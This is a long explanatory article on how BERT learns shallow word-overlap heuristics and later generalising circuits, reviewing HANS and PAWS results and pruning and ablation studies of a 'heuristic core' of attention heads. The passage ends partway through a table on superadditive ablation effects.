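# How shallow heuristics and generalising circuits emerge in neural networks during training

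## What are shallow heuristics and generalising circuits, and how are they found?

A shallow heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but fails on inputs where the intended task requires a different answer. A generalising circuit is a set of connected components inside a neural network that together compute the right answer on those inputs too. Networks often learn the heuristic early in training and the generalising circuit late, if at all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations as well as its outputs, try to find which components carry out each, and what happens to the heuristic's components when the generalising circuit forms.

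The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) gives the premise "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis "The president advised the doctor". The right answer is no, since the advice may have gone only one way. A model answers yes if it has learned that a premise entails any hypothesis that shares its words. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The doctor and the president spoke" and the hypothesis "The president spoke". Training rarely corrects the shortcut because pairs on which it works are much more common in the training data.

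### Two training sets and the tests that expose the shortcut

Much of the work on this example uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a corpus of more than three billion words. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of a single task, with one small output layer added.

The labelled examples for inference come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Its original sentences come from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. For each one, a crowdworker wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The resulting pairs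 are labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often the training pairs support or contradict three shortcuts based on sentence form. They then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which each shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples of each.

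| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | A pair it gets wrong | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
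| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

Each row's MNLI count includes the rows below it. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut is right. Guessing would score 50% on the pairs in the last column. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the president.

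The 261 contradicting pairs in MNLI do little to discourage the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them with a second shortcut about the word "not". BERT's design doesn't make this failure inevitable, though. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT answered nearly every HANS question correctly. But the extra pairs can also teach new shortcuts. When the added data left out passive sentences whose hypothesis follows from the premise, BERT got all of those sentences wrong, probably because the hypothesis never followed in the passive examples it did see there.

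Some HANS sentences are difficult, as crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample and linguists 97%. But difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain BERT's errors. Crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), while almost all of BERT's errors were on examples with the same right answer.

The second task is paraphrase identification, and its usual training set is QQP (Quora Question Pairs), which has more than 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language benchmarks that includes QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use identical words, and only 20% of those were not paraphrases. To create more non-paraphrases with identical words, they wrote a program that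 swaps words of the same grammatical type within a question and keeps the swaps that a language model rates as natural English. Five people then judged each pair. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The part of the dataset built from Quora questions is called PAWS-QQP.

BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. Since 31.3% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, a model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would do nearly as well. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports similar figures, 91.3% and 32.2%. Adding about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS-QQP score to 85.0% and left its QQP score unchanged. A model given only which words occur, not their order, gained one point from the same data.

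In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source or design, in this case one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. ID accuracy cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule because only 261 of MNLI's training pairs, about one in 1,500, contradict lexical overlap. If an ID test set has the same proportion, a model that gets every such pair wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point. McCoy and colleagues' BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 0% on swapped subjects and objects, while the one that Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned scored 83.3% and 86.7%. In the later study, MNLI accuracy levelled off early and HANS accuracy climbed long afterwards, so length of training probably accounts for some of the gap. Fine-tuning runs that differ only in random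 seed can also reach the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Even the better model had not mastered inference, since it got only 33% on clauses that begin with "if".

A low HANS score is behavioural evidence consistent with a model relying on word overlap, but it doesn't show what the model computes. The strict overlap rule applies to only about 2,400 of MNLI's training pairs, well under 1%, so a model that scores 84% on MNLI must be doing much more than applying that rule. Finding out what else it does requires examining its internal computations.

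### The parts of a transformer

BERT is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

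BERT also rescales the vector after each addition, and each MLP reads the stream only after the attention heads in the same layer have written to it.

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes non-negative weights that sum to one over the positions it can attend to, and writes a weighted sum of information from those positions. If a head at "doctor" in the hypothesis puts most of its weight on "doctor" in the premise, it can record that the word has occurred twice. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. The version of BERT in these studies has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

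Because of this additive design, a head in layer 4 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, which is how components form a circuit. The design also lets a researcher remove one component's contribution while the others still run.

Researchers also describe networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are stricter in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They require that activity along the direction both predict the property and affect what the model does.

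### Four methods, and what each can show

That condition matters because a component may correlate with a behaviour without causing it. Researchers often look for correlations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe can tell subjects from objects, the information is present, but Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the network may not use it. Similarly, a head may attend to repeated words without the network using its output. To show that a component causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change the component and see the behaviour change.

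**Ablation** directly tests whether a network relies on a component by removing that component's contribution. This means setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average output over the training data (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated input. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on the component. This does not show what the component computed, since removing a head that supplies something general, such as where one sentence ends, would also lower accuracy. If accuracy holds steady, the network may still have been using the component, because other parts can compensate for its loss. Activation patching tests the reverse, whether a component's activation can restore a correct answer. It copies the activation from an input that the model handles correctly into a run on one that it gets wrong. If the model then answers correctly, that activation was enough to change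 the outcome, at least for that pair of inputs.

**Pruning** searches for a subnetwork, which is what remains when some components are off, that can do the task alone. Bhaskar and colleagues give each head and each MLP layer an entry in a mask, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces it with its average output. During the search, the entries can take values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts them to keep the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty favours removing more components. At the end, every entry is rounded to 0 or 1. The model's own weights never change. Repeating the search at different sizes gives an estimate of effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork found whose accuracy on a chosen dataset is close to the full model's (within three percentage points in their study). Pruning can show that a subnetwork is sufficient for a given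 accuracy on given data, but not that it is the only one, and searches from different random seeds do find different subnetworks. The result also depends heavily on the data, since a subnetwork that matches the full model on MNLI need not match it on HANS. Pruning individual weights instead of whole heads can also produce a subnetwork that behaves quite unlike the original model.

**Sparse autoencoders** address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form it computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs x as Df + c. Training minimises

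‖x − (Df + c)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the other keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of D is a direction, and researchers interpret it by collecting the inputs that activate it. The result is a list of candidate features that nobody had to specify in advance. It is only a list of candidates: Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role or be illusory, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same model. An SAE feature therefore needs the same test as a head, which is to suppress or strengthen it and see whether the output moves.

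**Comparing checkpoints**, which are copies of the model saved during training, shows the order in which mechanisms and behaviours appear. A researcher can run any of the other methods on a series of checkpoints to see, for example, when a head starts attending to repeated words and whether HANS accuracy rises before or after that. The timing is known only to within the gap between saved copies. The order also doesn't show that the later mechanism needed the earlier one, because both may follow from something else in training. Intervening in training gives better evidence, for instance by changing the data or blocking the early mechanism and checking whether the later one still appears. Biderman and colleagues also worry that most circuit studies examine one model, and often one checkpoint, so a sequence seen in a single run may be an accident of its seed.

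### Three ways a heuristic and a later rule can be related

Suppose a model first relies on word overlap and later learns a rule based on who did what to whom. The later rule may **replace** the heuristic, using separate components while the early ones become inactive. Ablating the early components in the fully trained model should then have little effect on OOD accuracy. Researchers have used a similar account, based on competition between separate subnetworks, to explain grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

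Alternatively, the rule may **build on** the heuristic. A network has to match the two occurrences of "doctor" before it can detect that the doctor is the subject of one sentence and the object of the other, and heads that detect repeated words already do this matching. These heads alone support only the shortcut, but if the rule builds on them, ablating them should damage OOD accuracy because later components need their output. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that this is the case in BERT, where they find a "heuristic core" of heads common to all the subnetworks they examined.

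The remaining possibility is that the heuristic is still present but **suppressed**. The early components still push the model towards "entailment" whenever words repeat, but later components push it away more strongly. Ablating the early components should leave OOD accuracy unchanged or improve it, whereas ablating the later ones should make the model use the shortcut again.

That last experiment cannot by itself show whether the rule suppresses the shortcut or builds on it, because a model whose rule depends on early heads may also fall back on the shortcut when it loses the later ones. Researchers have to ablate the two groups separately and measure OOD accuracy each time. Even then, a null result is ambiguous if other components can compensate. The rule may also suppress the shortcut for some kinds of sentence and build on it for others within the same model.

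## Do subnetworks that generalise share parts with those that do not?

Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine attention heads in every subnetwork they extracted from a BERT model trained on MNLI, whether or not the subnetwork generalised. They were testing the competing subnetworks hypothesis, which holds that a later rule replaces a shallow heuristic. It predicts that subnetworks which generalise have few components in common with those which don't. It also predicts that the model's effective size falls when it starts to generalise, as researchers have reported for grokking, but BERT's effective size rose. The search for subnetworks almost certainly used only in-distribution data, which weakens the result on effective size more than the one on shared heads.

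### How the search for subnetworks works

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 61,360 steps, or five passes through the training data. They then froze its weights and searched for subnetworks using a mask with one entry for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. A subnetwork's sparsity is the share of these 156 components that the mask removes.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of plain zeros and ones, because a small change in an entry has no meaning. The search therefore draws each entry at random from a "hard-concrete" distribution and learns how to shift the odds. Each component has one learned number, log α. At every step the search draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the mask entry z:

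s = σ((2/3) · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the first line without the inner logarithm, apparently by mistake.) The second line stretches s slightly past both ends of that range and then clips it, so z can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still varies smoothly in between. z is exactly 1 in about 3% of draws when log α is 0, and in about 71% when log α is 3.

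The search adjusts the log α values to minimise

KL(full model's predictions, subnetwork's predictions) + λ₁ · gap + λ₂ · gap²

where the gap is the current sparsity minus the target. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It compares the subnetwork with the full model, so reproducing one of BERT's mistakes counts as a success. Gradient ascent on λ₁ and λ₂ keeps the sparsity close to its target, which rises from zero during the search. For a target of 50% it rises over the first 9,000 of 9,300 steps.

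Bhaskar and colleagues ran this search 12 times at each of two sparsities, changing only the random seed. All the MNLI runs prune the same fine-tuned BERT, so differences between them come from the search and do not measure how much one fine-tuned model differs from another. Changing a learning rate by a factor of three also made the search unstable.

### Similar MNLI accuracy, very different HANS accuracy

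At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks scored within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI. Their HANS scores were far apart. On sentences with an "if" clause, where the full model gets 33.0%, they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetworks also differed in which sentences they could handle:

| | Swapped subject and object | "If" clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
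| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

A score of 50.2% is no better than guessing, but it is still a change in behaviour, because a model that follows the shortcut scores close to zero on these pairs. The subnetworks also stayed close to the full model on the HANS pairs where the shortcut is right, so they had not simply become more likely to answer "no" to everything. Each run seems to have kept a different part of whatever BERT uses to go beyond word overlap.

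At 70% sparsity, virtually every subnetwork failed to generalise to nearly every type of sentence that contradicts a shortcut, and did slightly better than the full model on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. MNLI accuracy was still 74–76%, seven to nine points below the full model. This shows that something close to the heuristic can run by itself and get most of MNLI right, but not that it accounts for all of BERT's MNLI accuracy.

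In a further series with three seeds, HANS accuracy fell fairly smoothly as sparsity increased, and no subnetwork sparser than 30% generalised as well as the full model. The "generalising" subnetworks in this comparison therefore generalise only in part, while the "non-generalising" ones don't generalise at all.

The QQP model gave similar results at 30% and 60% sparsity. These results are weaker evidence, because that model labelled only 14.8% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP correctly to begin with, so it had little generalisation to lose.

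### Nine shared heads, and how many to expect by chance

Nine heads appear in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, 12 at each sparsity. To judge whether this is surprising, Bhaskar and colleagues worked out how many heads 12 randomly chosen subnetworks would share at 70% sparsity. A given head survives one random pruning with probability 0.3 and all 12 with probability 0.3¹², so the expected number is

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

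The correct figure is even lower, because no run removed an MLP layer, although the mask allowed it. A subnetwork at 70% sparsity therefore keeps about 47 of the 156 components, made up of all 12 MLP layers and about 35 of the 144 heads. This lowers the expected overlap to about 0.000006.

Bhaskar and colleagues also counted how often each head survived. The 12 subnetworks at 50% sparsity have 65 heads on average; 18 heads appear in all of them and 32 in none. Heads that survive more often at 50% sparsity also tend to survive more often at 70%, with a rank correlation of 0.82. In the QQP model, eight heads appear in every subnetwork, and five of them are among the nine from MNLI. Random sets of eight and nine heads would share only 0.5 heads on average. Since the two models were fine-tuned on different tasks but started from the same pretrained BERT, this overlap suggests that pretraining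 had already made the shared heads useful for comparing sentences.

However, uniform random choice is an unfair comparison because it assumes that all heads are equally likely to survive. There was already good reason to doubt this. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* recounts that earlier researchers had removed most of BERT's heads by ranking them on importance scores, which works only if some heads matter much more than others. All 12 searches also minimise the same loss on the same model, so they will tend to return the same important heads. Suppose that 17 heads each had a 95% chance of surviving any one search at 70% sparsity. Then 17 × 0.95¹², or about nine, would survive all 12. The tiny chance figure shows that the search is consistent, which would be true whether BERT's heuristic and its later rule were intertwined or separate.

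Some overlap is also unavoidable. Any subnetwork that does well on MNLI needs the abilities the task requires, such as telling the premise from the hypothesis, regardless of how it handles swapped subjects and objects. Two random sets of 65 heads out of 144 share about 29 on average, so the subnetworks at 50% sparsity would very likely overlap even by chance.

The MLP layers leave a larger gap in the evidence. Every subnetwork contains all 12 of them, and they hold about two-thirds of the weights in BERT's transformer layers. If the heuristic and the rule used different neurons within the same MLP layer, a mask that can only keep or remove whole layers would not separate them.

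### What changes when BERT starts to generalise

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the pruning on checkpoints from fine-tuning, at every multiple of 5% sparsity and with three seeds each. They measured the effective size at each checkpoint on MNLI, HANS and an equal mixture of the two. It stayed roughly flat on MNLI, but on HANS and the mixture it rose steeply as HANS accuracy rose. They also found the same nine heads in the MNLI subnetworks at the checkpoint immediately before HANS accuracy began to climb.

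Part of the rise follows from the definition of effective size, which only requires a subnetwork to match the full model's accuracy. Before BERT generalises, it misclassifies nearly all the HANS pairs that contradict a shortcut, and a very small subnetwork can match that accuracy. After BERT learns to classify most of the swapped sentences correctly, a subnetwork has to keep the components that produce those answers. The rise therefore shows that the new behaviour needs components that the heuristic subnetworks lack, but not that it needs many.

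The nine heads are better evidence that the rule did not replace the heuristic. If the rule had taken over BERT's handling of ordinary MNLI pairs, a search for the components that matter on MNLI should select different heads before and after BERT generalises. It selects the same nine, and the sparsest subnetworks of the fully trained model still follow the heuristic, so the early heads did not become inactive. We would expect this whether the rule builds on the heuristic or merely suppresses it, because the heuristic's heads would still be present in both cases.

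### Which data the search used

The effective size on HANS means what it appears to mean only if the search selected for subnetworks that do well on HANS. The search almost certainly used only MNLI or QQP examples. Bhaskar and colleagues describe HANS and PAWS-QQP only as tests for the finished subnetworks. In the README for the *Heuristic Core* (2024) code repository, they describe the pruning script as closely modelled on run_glue.py, a widely used script for fine-tuning on benchmarks such as MNLI and QQP. Their worked example uses MNLI, and the settings for the effective-size runs are in the same launch script as those for the main MNLI runs.

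This matters because so few MNLI pairs contradict the shortcut. A head that helps only with those pairs barely affects the loss, so the pressure towards sparsity will remove it, however many such heads BERT's rule uses. The search could therefore miss a small subnetwork that generalises, which makes the effective size on HANS an upper bound on the number of components that generalisation needs. The finding that sparser subnetworks generalise worse also partly reflects the search objective.

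The objection is weaker if the generalising subnetwork is small and also fits the training data, as the competing-subnetworks account holds. If BERT had such a subnetwork, with about 47 components and a score of, say, 82% on MNLI, it would probably have matched the full model's MNLI predictions better than the heuristic subnetworks did, and the search at 70% sparsity would have tended to favour it. Instead, all 12 runs ended at 74–76%. Gradient descent may have missed a better solution every time, but the results make it less likely that BERT has a compact rule that handles MNLI well by itself. They provide little evidence about whether it has a compact set of heads that handles HANS but not the rest of MNLI.

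### Simplified models that lose the ability to generalise

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, provide a case where fitting a simplified model to in-distribution data hides an ability that the original has. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings of correctly nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested them on predicting the right closing bracket. The models became nearly perfect on arrangements absent from the training data and reached about 75% on deeper nesting. The models seem to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

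Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines how much attention one position pays to another. Using 1,000 training strings, they found the few directions along which these vectors varied most and discarded the rest. With four directions kept, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements, its predictions often differed from those of the original, which was still nearly perfect. Simplifying the vectors by grouping them into clusters produced the same kind of gap. Studying only the simplified model would therefore have led researchers to underestimate how well the original generalises.

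A third simplification, which used no data, put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. So simplifying a model does not in itself destroy generalisation, and the losses probably came from using training strings to choose what to keep.

Larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions were also harder to approximate on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The generalisation gap varied with the kind of prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that it is widest where a model must use one feature exactly, as in matching brackets, and narrower where many local clues point to the answer. Telling "The doctor advised the president" from "The president advised the doctor" seems closer to bracket matching, so pruning BERT on MNLI data probably risks a wide gap too. Bhaskar and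 colleagues, two of whom also worked on this earlier study, describe their own result as a similar generalisation gap.

### Searches that include out-of-distribution data

The obvious remedy is to search with examples on which the shortcut fails. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) had already tried this with BERT. They took a model fine-tuned on MNLI, added out-of-distribution training examples to the data used to find the mask, and evaluated the subnetworks on the HANS test set. Subnetworks at sparsities from 20% to 70% scored nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full model on MNLI.

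This does not refute the idea that generalisation needs a large subnetwork, because Liu and colleagues' mask could keep or remove each weight individually. Bhaskar and colleagues had 156 components to choose from, whereas BERT has about 84 million weights in its transformer layers. With that much freedom, choosing a mask can amount to training a new model. Liu and colleagues' search also found subnetworks with very high HANS accuracy in a pretrained BERT that had never been fine-tuned on inference, although they did worse on MNLI. That BERT had not learned the task, so the search must have supplied much of the solution. The result for the fine-tuned model therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning had left a compact rule inside it.

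Liu and colleagues also show that the loss matters, not just the data. In one set of runs they used only MNLI examples but combined the subnetwork's predictions with those of a simple classifier that knew only about word overlap. This loss gives a subnetwork little reward for examples the classifier already gets right. The resulting subnetworks did better on HANS than the full model and slightly worse on MNLI. Even an ordinary loss on MNLI labels gave a slight improvement on HANS, the opposite of what Bhaskar and colleagues found. The finding that sparser subnetworks generalise worse therefore applies to one kind of mask and one loss, and doesn't hold for pruning in general.

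Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied subnetwork probing to a more controlled problem. They trained small transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to turn sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects ("The child gave the pen on the table to Liam"). In the generalisation set, they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

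The mask again covers individual weights and uses the hard-concrete distribution, but Kumon and Yanaka minimised a different loss:

average error on the correct answers + λ · expected number of weights kept

The mask that selects the subnetwork was trained on one part of the generalisation set and tested on the other. The loss rewards correct answers even on examples the full model gets wrong, so a subnetwork can do better than the full model.

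| Task | What the phrase modifies | Full model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork's ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% | 98.3% |

For indirect objects, the weights needed for over 90% accuracy were present in a network that scored about half that, and other weights apparently interfered with them. An MNLI-style search preserves the full model's behaviour on ordinary examples, so it would not have favoured separating the two sets of weights. The 12.4% in the last row also suggests that training a mask could not produce just any behaviour. But the training did use examples of the new sentence pattern, so the mask's scores don't measure unaided generalisation.

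The timing differs from the BERT results too. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy on indirect objects kept improving through all 500 passes over the training data, while the full model's accuracy barely changed. The network was acquiring components that could generalise, but they had little effect on its overall behaviour.

Even the subnetworks that generalised better did not rely only on grammatical rules. Kumon and Yanaka removed grammatical information from the activations with LEACE, a method that alters them so that no linear classifier can recover the chosen property better than a constant guess. When they removed all information about how words group into phrases, the accuracy of the indirect-object subnetworks fell almost to zero. Accuracy fell much less when they removed only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. A rule based on grammar should need exactly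 that information, so the subnetwork must have had another way to get those sentences right. In translation, its accuracy without the relevant grammatical information was mostly stable after 200 passes, while its accuracy with the information intact kept rising. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the network learned a non-compositional solution early and kept it while slowly learning one that relied more on grammar.

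In the same kind of small model, what the network learned about phrases attached to direct objects seems to interfere with how it handles phrases attached to subjects. The training data contained these phrases only on direct objects. Removing the information about that position considerably raised the accuracy of the subnetworks for modified subjects, especially for logical formulas.

The direct test for BERT would be to train a mask over whole heads on HANS, which none of these studies did. Such a search could keep the 156-entry mask and the comparison with the full model's predictions, add some of the HANS sentence templates to the MNLI data, and measure accuracy on the remaining templates. The mask would have too few entries to learn much of the task itself. A small generalising subnetwork without the nine heads would be strong evidence that BERT's rule is separate from its heuristic.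 If every generalising subnetwork still contained them, searching only on MNLI could no longer explain the overlap.

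## Do the shared attention heads compute shallow heuristics?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that the nine heads found in every subnetwork compute shallow features, such as whether a word occurs in both sentences. The fact that the subnetworks share these heads does not show what the heads compute, but other evidence supports the claim fairly well for some of them. The name "heuristic core" also suggests that the heads produce the shortcut answer, but the ablations support that for only two of them. Three of the early heads matter most on the pairs where BERT has to avoid the shortcut.

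### What the nine heads attend to

Five of the nine heads are in layers 2 to 4, and the other four are in layers 8 to 10. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Given "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", they link the two occurrences of "doctor" and the two of "president", despite the different order. Other heads in the low layers attend to the previous or next token. The heads in the higher layers are harder to characterise, but they often attend to the separator, a special token between the two sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may collect information from the whole input.

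These patterns are simple, but they only show where a head reads from. At position i, a head writes

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and W is a matrix that determines which information the head copies and in what form. The attention pattern gives us aᵢⱼ and nothing else. By layer 4, the vector for "doctor" in the premise may already include the fact that the doctor is the subject of the sentence. A head that links the two occurrences of "doctor" could copy "this word is in the premise", which is all that the overlap shortcut needs. It could also copy "this word is the subject of the premise", which is what a rule about who advised whom needs. Both heads would have the same attention pattern. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves note that attention patterns have misled researchers before.

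A head with simple attention can also be part of a sophisticated computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how far their average behaviour departs from that of a head whose attention depends only on which tokens are present and how often they co-occur. Duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words, and previous-token heads rank near the bottom. But the duplicate-token heads feed into "name movers", which rank high and help the model predict which person a sentence will mention next. Previous-token heads similarly feed into induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

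The shortcut may be in the MLP layers rather than the attention heads. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) locates a collection of arithmetic heuristics in the MLP layers of the language model Llama3-8B, while a few attention heads only supply those layers with the numbers and the operator. BERT's MLP layers, which all remain in every subnetwork, could similarly be turning word matches into the answer "entailment".

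### What BERT loses without each head

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore ablated the nine heads one at a time in the fully trained MNLI model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and L4H0 means head 0 in layer 4. The four HANS columns cover only pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The column for prepositional phrases has premises like "The tourist by the manager saw the artists". The last column has premises like "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", which does not entail that the tourists shouted.

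| Head removed | MNLI | Swapped subject and object | Prepositional phrase | "If" clause | Clause after "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| L2H3 | −0.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| L2H5 | +0.1 | −16.4 | −14.9 | −4.5 | −9.8 |
| L3H7 | +0.2 | −18.1 | −13.3 | −4.8 | −10.4 |
| L3H11 | +0.2 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| L4H0 | −0.4 | −41.3 | −31.7 | −11.8 | −20.7 |
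| L8H2 | +0.4 | −2.2 | −4.0 | −1.4 | −5.9 |
| L8H11 | −2.3 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| L9H9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +3.1 | −1.0 |
| L10H10 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +8.1 | +5.3 |
| L2H5, L3H7 and L4H0 | −2.9 | −83.1 | −62.4 | −12.9 | −28.7 |
| Average head outside the core | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Each HANS column has 1,000 pairs, so changes of a point or two may be noise. But removing L4H0 alone lowers accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 45.4%, while MNLI accuracy barely changes, from 83.3% to 82.9%. Removing L2H5 or L3H7 has smaller effects of the same kind. If these heads only computed the shortcut, removing them should have left HANS accuracy unchanged or improved it. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that we can't make BERT more robust by deleting its "heuristic" heads.

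L8H11 and L10H10 behave differently from the other seven heads. Removing either one lowers MNLI accuracy by about two points, more than removing any of the others, and raises accuracy on "if" clauses, by 4.6 points for L8H11 and 8.1 for L10H10. We would expect this of a head that pushes BERT towards the shortcut answer, because the push would help on most MNLI pairs and do harm where the shortcut fails. Removing L8H11 raises accuracy in all four HANS columns, although not by much. L10H10 seems to matter only for the two kinds of sentence with an embedded clause, so it may contribute to the constituent shortcut and have little to do with word overlap.

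However, the right answer for every HANS pair in the table is "non-entailment". Anything that makes BERT less inclined to answer "entailment" will raise these scores, even if it doesn't involve a shortcut. To tell whether a shortcut is involved, we would also need each head's effect on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues report these figures for GPT-2 but not for BERT.

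We should therefore distinguish extracting a feature from using it to reach an answer. The shortcut and the intended rule can both start from the fact that "doctor" occurs in the two sentences. L4H0 probably extracts a feature of this kind, whereas L8H11 is a better candidate for turning such features into the shortcut answer.

### Why the search keeps heads that MNLI accuracy hardly needs

The search for subnetworks is designed to preserve BERT's predictions on ordinary MNLI pairs, and it kept L2H5, L3H7 and L4H0 every time, even though removing any one of them from the full model lowers MNLI accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is probably because other heads can do the same work. They make up for the loss of a single head in the full model, but few of them remain in a subnetwork at 70% sparsity. The joint ablation supports this. Removing all three heads together lowers MNLI accuracy by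 2.9 points, whereas the changes from removing each one separately add up to a loss of only 0.1 points.

So the three heads are probably useful both to the sparse subnetworks that follow the shortcut and to the full model when it avoids the shortcut. This fits the idea that the two solutions use the same features.

The joint ablation also gives some evidence against the claim that the heads compute the heuristic. Without L2H5, L3H7 and L4H0, BERT gets 3.6% of the swapped pairs right and wrongly answers "entailment" on the rest. If the shortcut depended on these heads to detect shared words, removing them should have weakened it, but BERT follows it more closely than before. Perhaps the remaining heads detect enough of the overlap. Or perhaps BERT leans towards "entailment" unless it finds a mismatch between the sentences, in which case part of the heuristic is a failure to notice differences.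 To investigate, one could remove the three heads from a subnetwork that already follows the shortcut, or from a checkpoint saved before BERT generalised, and see whether the shortcut survives.

### Is the joint damage greater than the sum of its parts?

Bhaskar and colleagues call the effect of ablating the three heads superadditive, meaning that removing them together causes a larger drop than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Their figures support this for two of the four kinds of HANS pair.

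| Pairs | Accuracy of the full model | Sum of the three single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 86.7% | 75.8 | 83.1 |
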